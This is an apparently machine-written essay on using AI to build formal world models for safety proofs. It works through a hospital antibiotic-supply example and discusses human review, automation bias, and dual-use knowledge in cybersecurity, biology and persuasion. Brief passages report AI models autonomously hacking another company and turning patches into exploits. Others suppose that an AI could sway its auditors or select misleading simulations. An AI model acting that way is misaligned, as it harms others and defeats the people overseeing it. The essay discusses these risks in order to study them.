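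Dalrymple also wanted early demonstrations to avoid unsettled science. He looked for areas that were "known in principle", where researchers already had a solid informal consensus and could make the measurements they needed. The difficulty should come mainly from "a lot of moving parts", as in a power grid or a supply chain. The division of labour between scientists and AI looks most plausible for such systems, because scientists have already made many of the hardest choices.

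ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, within a programme that now has £59 million. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to its programme page. But near the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably select none of them. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", he recalled in a November 2025 interview with ARIA. The chief executive soon agreed.

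Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. However, the METR data that accompanied the interview were about software research and development. They are good evidence that AI could soon write formal models and proofs, but weaker evidence that it could choose the variables for a model of a hospital.

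By May 2026, Ammann had moved the £18 million into the programme's tools. Her thesis gives three of these tools' functions that bear directly on world models:

- Authoring tools should let people and AI develop a model together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text.
- Elicitation tools should help people state their goals and assumptions, even when their knowledge is tacit or spread among several people.
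- Auditing tools should help people judge a model by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

If this succeeds, a small team could supervise a much larger group of AI agents. The thesis presents this as an aim and reports no test of it. The change of plan makes ARIA rely more on frontier companies for modelling work, but it puts more money into keeping people in charge of the assumptions.

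### A hospital's antibiotic

Ammann lists drug supply chains as a possible application. Imagine an AI system that orders one antibiotic for a hospital every morning. The specification is that the pharmacy never runs out. A second AI, the modeller, helps the staff to write the world model, starting with

stock tomorrow = stock today + deliveries − use

The modeller can supply this equation by itself. It then reads two years of records and finds that the hospital never used more than 30 vials in a day and never waited more than four days for a delivery. If those limits hold, the hospital is safe as long as the vials in stock and on order, counted after each morning's order, come to at least

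30 × (4 + 1) = 150

The extra day covers use on the day the delivery arrives. A theorem prover can confirm that the stock never runs out in this model.

The pharmacist then points out that the pharmacy ran out several times during those two years. On those days, the records show how many vials it had, not how many the patients needed. If need can reach 40 vials a day, the target becomes 200 vials. A capable AI might have suspected that the records understated need if they showed that stock had fallen to zero.

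A nurse adds that the wards keep spare vials and take more whenever they hear the drug is scarce, so demand rises just when deliveries slow. Nobody had recorded this, and the nurse had never thought of it as information about the supply chain.

The purchasing manager remembers that the drug's only factory once closed for two months, before the records began. Even at 30 vials a day, a 60-day delay requires 30 × 61 = 1,830 vials. The hospital normally uses about 20 a day, so that stock would last three months, and many vials would expire if their shelf life were only two months. Ordering more cannot solve the problem. The hospital could find a second supplier, or weaken the specification so that some patients, chosen by doctors, may receive a different antibiotic.

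| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as running out | Doctors and pharmacists | It depends on who can safely take another drug |
| The equation for the stock | AI | It is bookkeeping |
| The highest daily use | AI, with the pharmacist's corrections | The records omit unmet need |
| Whether wards hoard the drug | Nurses, with questions from the AI | The behaviour is not in the records |
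| The longest delay to prepare for | Purchasing staff and managers | Past delays do not limit future ones, and caution costs money |
| The number of vials to order, and the proof | AI and the theorem prover | Both follow from the other decisions |

Nothing in the table requires more scientific ability than the hospital's staff already have, and a fairly modest AI could probably do its share. The hard part is getting the right people to mention the right facts. If the modeller showed the nurse a simulated shortage in which the wards order exactly as usual, she might tell the modeller about the cupboards. That would require the modeller to think of simulating a shortage and the hospital to invite the nurse.

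### How much people can review

A real supply model might cover thousands of drugs. In the discussion of the Open Agency Architecture, davidad considered the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He replied that the right abstractions might make the statements surprisingly short. He also said that at Google, at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines of code.

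That analogy is only partly reassuring. At 200 lines an hour, three people would each need 50 hours to review a model of 10,000 lines, and an AI could rewrite it overnight. Google's engineers can also run their code and fix what fails, but a hospital may not find out that its model of a factory closure is wrong until a factory closes.

Epidemic modelling shows how the work of reviewing AI-written papers could grow. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes AI agents that take a question about an epidemic and produce a complete paper. It estimates that a human expert would need about 38 hours for the same work, including five for a literature review of 30 papers and eight to develop the model. This figure is based on standard estimates of task length, not on timing an expert. If properly reviewing each finished paper took a quarter as long, ten papers a day would require about 95 hours of review.

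People could review only the assumptions and leave the proofs to a checker. For the antibiotic, they would review a page of statements about use, delays and hoarding. But someone has to decide which lines count as assumptions, and an AI that drafts the page influences what the reviewers look at.

Reviewers may also trust the AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category for about 80 per cent of the scans when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the accuracy of the very experienced fell from 82 per cent to less than 50 per cent. A mistaken world model could be harder to reject, since it may come with a clear explanation and a valid proof.

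ASKEM's testers found that decision-makers would be more confident in its models than in traditional ones because the models were more transparent. That confidence is justified if people use the transparency to check the assumptions, but a well-organised list of assumptions can also reassure people who never read it. Dalrymple warned that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the formal model, because such explanations are often untrue. Simulated runs are safer evidence as long as trusted software produces them directly from the model, although the AI can still choose which runs to show.

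### Choices hidden in the formalization

The division of labour also assumes that putting a decision into formal language adds no new decisions. The antibiotic model shows how this can fail. To turn the equation into a program, the modeller has to put the day's events in order. Suppose it writes:

1. Receive any delivery.
2. Give patients the drug.

The target of 150 vials depends on this order of events. If the van actually comes in the evening, after the wards have taken what they need, the stock has to last one more day, so the target should be 30 × 6 = 180 vials. With only 150, the shelf could be empty for a whole day while patients need 30 vials. The staff never chose that order, and the AI may not have treated it as a choice.

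Modellers had this difficulty long before language models. *Research perspectives on animal health in the era of artificial intelligence* notes that health managers may regard disease models as black boxes because the assumptions "often became hidden in the code or equations". *An algebraic framework for structured epidemic modelling* gives an example from April 2020, when a leading American health institute compared epidemic models using verbal summaries and simulated results, neither of which allows a precise comparison of how the models are built.

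Better modelling languages can help. *EMULSION* (Picault, Huang and colleagues, 2019) puts a disease model's structure, processes and numbers in a text file that biologists and economists can read and correct. In such a file, "deliveries arrive before the morning round" could be a line of its own, and a pharmacist would probably object to it. But the language can only express that line if its designers anticipated that the time of delivery might matter.

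Another precaution is to have two AI systems formalize the same description separately. If one calculates 150 vials and the other 180, a computer can trace the difference to the time of delivery, and the pharmacist can ask the driver. But if both systems assume the delivery comes first, there will be no difference to trace.

So an AI that only formalizes can still make a choice on which the hospital's safety depends. It does not need outstanding scientific ability to make this choice well, because it only has to notice that the description does not specify the time and ask about it. But the formalization benchmarks described earlier scored the finished models, not whether the AI noticed such gaps and asked about them.

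## Whether the knowledge a modeller needs is itself dangerous

Writing the hospital's antibiotic model takes attention to detail, and an AI could do little harm with knowledge of how a pharmacy stocks its shelves. Modelling how a virus spreads, how an intruder gets into a network or what changes people's minds requires more dangerous knowledge. To prove that an AI system will not cause harm in one of these ways, the modeller has to represent what makes the harm succeed. The modeller then has a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used to protect people or to harm them.

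Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's AI models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information someone needs to create a bioweapon also goes into antidotes and vaccines. If the same is true in every domain, nobody can get a world model of a serious danger from a harmless AI. But the overlap varies between domains, and understanding how something is done is not the same as being able to do it.

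### A safety check that finds a way in

Suppose an office wants to prove that nobody can get from its visitor Wi-Fi to its payroll records. The world model lists the machines and, for each pair, whether someone who controls one can take over the other. The verifier follows these links outwards from the Wi-Fi. If none of them leads to the payroll server, the office has its proof. Otherwise, the verifier reports the route, which might run through a printer. That report shows an administrator which printer to disconnect, but it would also show an intruder how to reach the payroll records.

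The model could still do harm after the printer is fixed. If the model describes common types of machine, someone could enter another office's layout and get a list of ways into that office.

*Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks AI systems that anyone can download, describes a real case from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Anyone able to work backwards from a fix could find the weakness it repaired. Knowing how to carry out such an attack is close to being able to do it, because the attack is itself software. That July, OpenAI's models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own.

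### How much each model gives away

| What the model describes | What it has to contain | What a wrongdoer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking trains | Speeds, slopes and braking rates | How far a train takes to stop, which is no secret |
| A hospital's drug supply | Stocks, delays and suppliers | Which factory's closure would cause a shortage |
| The spread of an epidemic | Contact rates, infectious periods and R₀ | How large an outbreak might be, but not how to make a virus |
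| Network intrusion | Weaknesses and links between machines | A way in |
| Mass persuasion | What changes people's opinions | How to change them |
| Harmful biology | What makes a molecule or DNA sequence dangerous | Which ones are dangerous, and why |

The epidemic models behind the herd-immunity thresholds took R₀ as a given number and contained nothing about which features of a virus raise or lower it. Someone could not learn from them how to make a virus spread faster.

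A model that has to recognise a harmful DNA sequence must include the features that make it harmful. A program that scores sequences by danger could also guide a search for dangerous ones, so its owners would have to control who uses it. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* lists a report on Radical Numerics, a company that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Working offline would help a laboratory keep its research private, but would also make misuse harder for the company to notice.

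### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little experience worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

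Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

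The AI group did get further. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

The trial is weak evidence about an AI that knows enough to write a good world model. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice. An AI that gets such details wrong would also write a poor world model. The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026. The result seems to show that knowledge on a screen does not give anyone laboratory skill, but only if the AI had that knowledge.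 Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that conclusion, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

### What newer models know about biology

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have kept rising since 2025, when o3 scored 44 per cent, twice the experts' average. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models in 2026 scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as high as teams of top virologists. Beginners who answered with an AI's help scored only 28 per cent in a study published in February 2026. The choice of models may explain some of this difference, but the beginners probably also failed to use much of what the AI could do alone.

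Working out on paper why an experiment failed is more like modelling than like laboratory work. So the test scores suggest that AI systems are gaining the knowledge a modeller needs faster than they are giving beginners the ability to use it.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which, according to the company, require "rare expertise and judgment". Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model has reached CB-1, so it errs on the side of caution.

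Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. They had found similar weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment, in the slightly older Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses would also make Opus 5.5 bad at writing a model of unfamiliar biology. An AI that overcame them might write a good one, but it would probably also cross CB-2. Such an AI may arrive soon, since Anthropic said in June 2026 that its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was already "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

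An AI does not have to be a leading system to know established biology. Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model from October 2026, as having reached CB-1, so an AI can be dangerous without being among the most capable of its time.

One test result also hints that an AI can be good at modelling something without being good at designing it. In one part of the test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the far more capable Mythos 5.1, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. If this pattern were general, a developer might build an AI that could model a biological danger without being able to create one, though a single part of one test is thin evidence for that.

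Knowledge is also only one of the barriers to an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. AI could supply some of the expertise but does not directly supply the materials. As for an AI acting by itself, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological-weapons project.

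### Persuasion without a theory of persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI can change people's opinions, not what it knows about them. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems ranged from ChatGPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

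Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The researchers could not establish why making more claims persuades people.

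An AI can be highly persuasive without a scientific account of persuasion, so withholding that account would do little to reduce the danger.

A modeller of persuasion also has to decide how long an effect must last to count as harm. Among the people who answered again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A model based only on opinions at the end of the conversation would greatly overstate the lasting change, though a short-lived change could still matter the day before an election.

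The study is also relevant to checking world models. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with harmful aims could sway the people who audit it. An AI defending its own world model in conversation could make more claims than reviewers have time to check, which is a reason to let them query the world model directly instead of questioning the AI that wrote it.

### Ways to limit the danger

Developers could confine a modeller to one domain. An AI that knows only railways can write a model of trains without learning any virology. Confinement helps much less when the domain is dangerous, because a narrow AI can still know a great deal about its one domain. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised biology models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. It adds that a relatively small model,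 trained on the right biological data, can do such work.

A developer can also block dangerous uses of a general AI instead of removing its knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while access to Mythos 5.1 is restricted. A railway could use Fable 5.1 to write its world model. The safeguards might block the work of a team modelling dangerous pathogens, which would then have to apply for access to Mythos 5.1. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet the users of their advanced capabilities.

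In some cases, a coarse bound lets the modeller leave out the dangerous mechanism. A city preparing for an unknown virus could assume that it spreads as fast as measles, with an R₀ of about 15. The herd-immunity threshold is then 1 − 1/15, or about 93 per cent. Planning for this is expensive, but it doesn't require knowing how to make a virus contagious. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages is a similar precaution. It reduced persuasion in the experiment, although nobody could explain why claims persuade. However, it worked only on average, and a proof would need a limit that holds for every listener. For harmful DNA, the only coarse rule is to refuse every unfamiliar sequence.

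The finished model needs protection as well, whoever wrote it. Its owners could keep it secret, but then fewer people could check it. The hospital needed a pharmacist, a nurse and a purchasing manager to correct a model of one antibiotic. For a model of dangerous pathogens, each extra reviewer might find an error but might also leak the model.

The owners could instead let outsiders submit a design and receive only the answer "safe" or "unsafe". But an honest engineer wouldn't learn what to fix, and a patient attacker could still learn a lot, since 20 yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one possibility among about a million. RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent people from using AI to try to develop weapons, and recommends combining access restrictions with other measures, such as screening orders for the materials.

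### How long a restriction lasts

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that define the models, so anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot take it back. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on its general index of ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber abilities, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October.

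If open models follow Opus 5.5 with the same lag, an open model of similar general ability will appear around January 2027, or by April with the longer lag. These dates are rough because the general index does not measure knowledge of pathogens specifically, and because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. But even a one-year lag would be short compared with the time it takes to build a vaccine factory. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

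This weakens the case for keeping strong AI away from people who write world models. If the same knowledge will soon be free to download, defenders who go without it gain only a few months of secrecy. A team that is not in a hurry could even do the work with an existing open model. That would give attackers no new AI, but the team would still have to protect anything dangerous in the finished world model.

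The option is available only for work that a slightly older AI can do. If modelling unfamiliar biology requires the best current AI, the modeller has to use abilities that are not yet public, and restricting access to that AI does the most good in the months before open models catch up.
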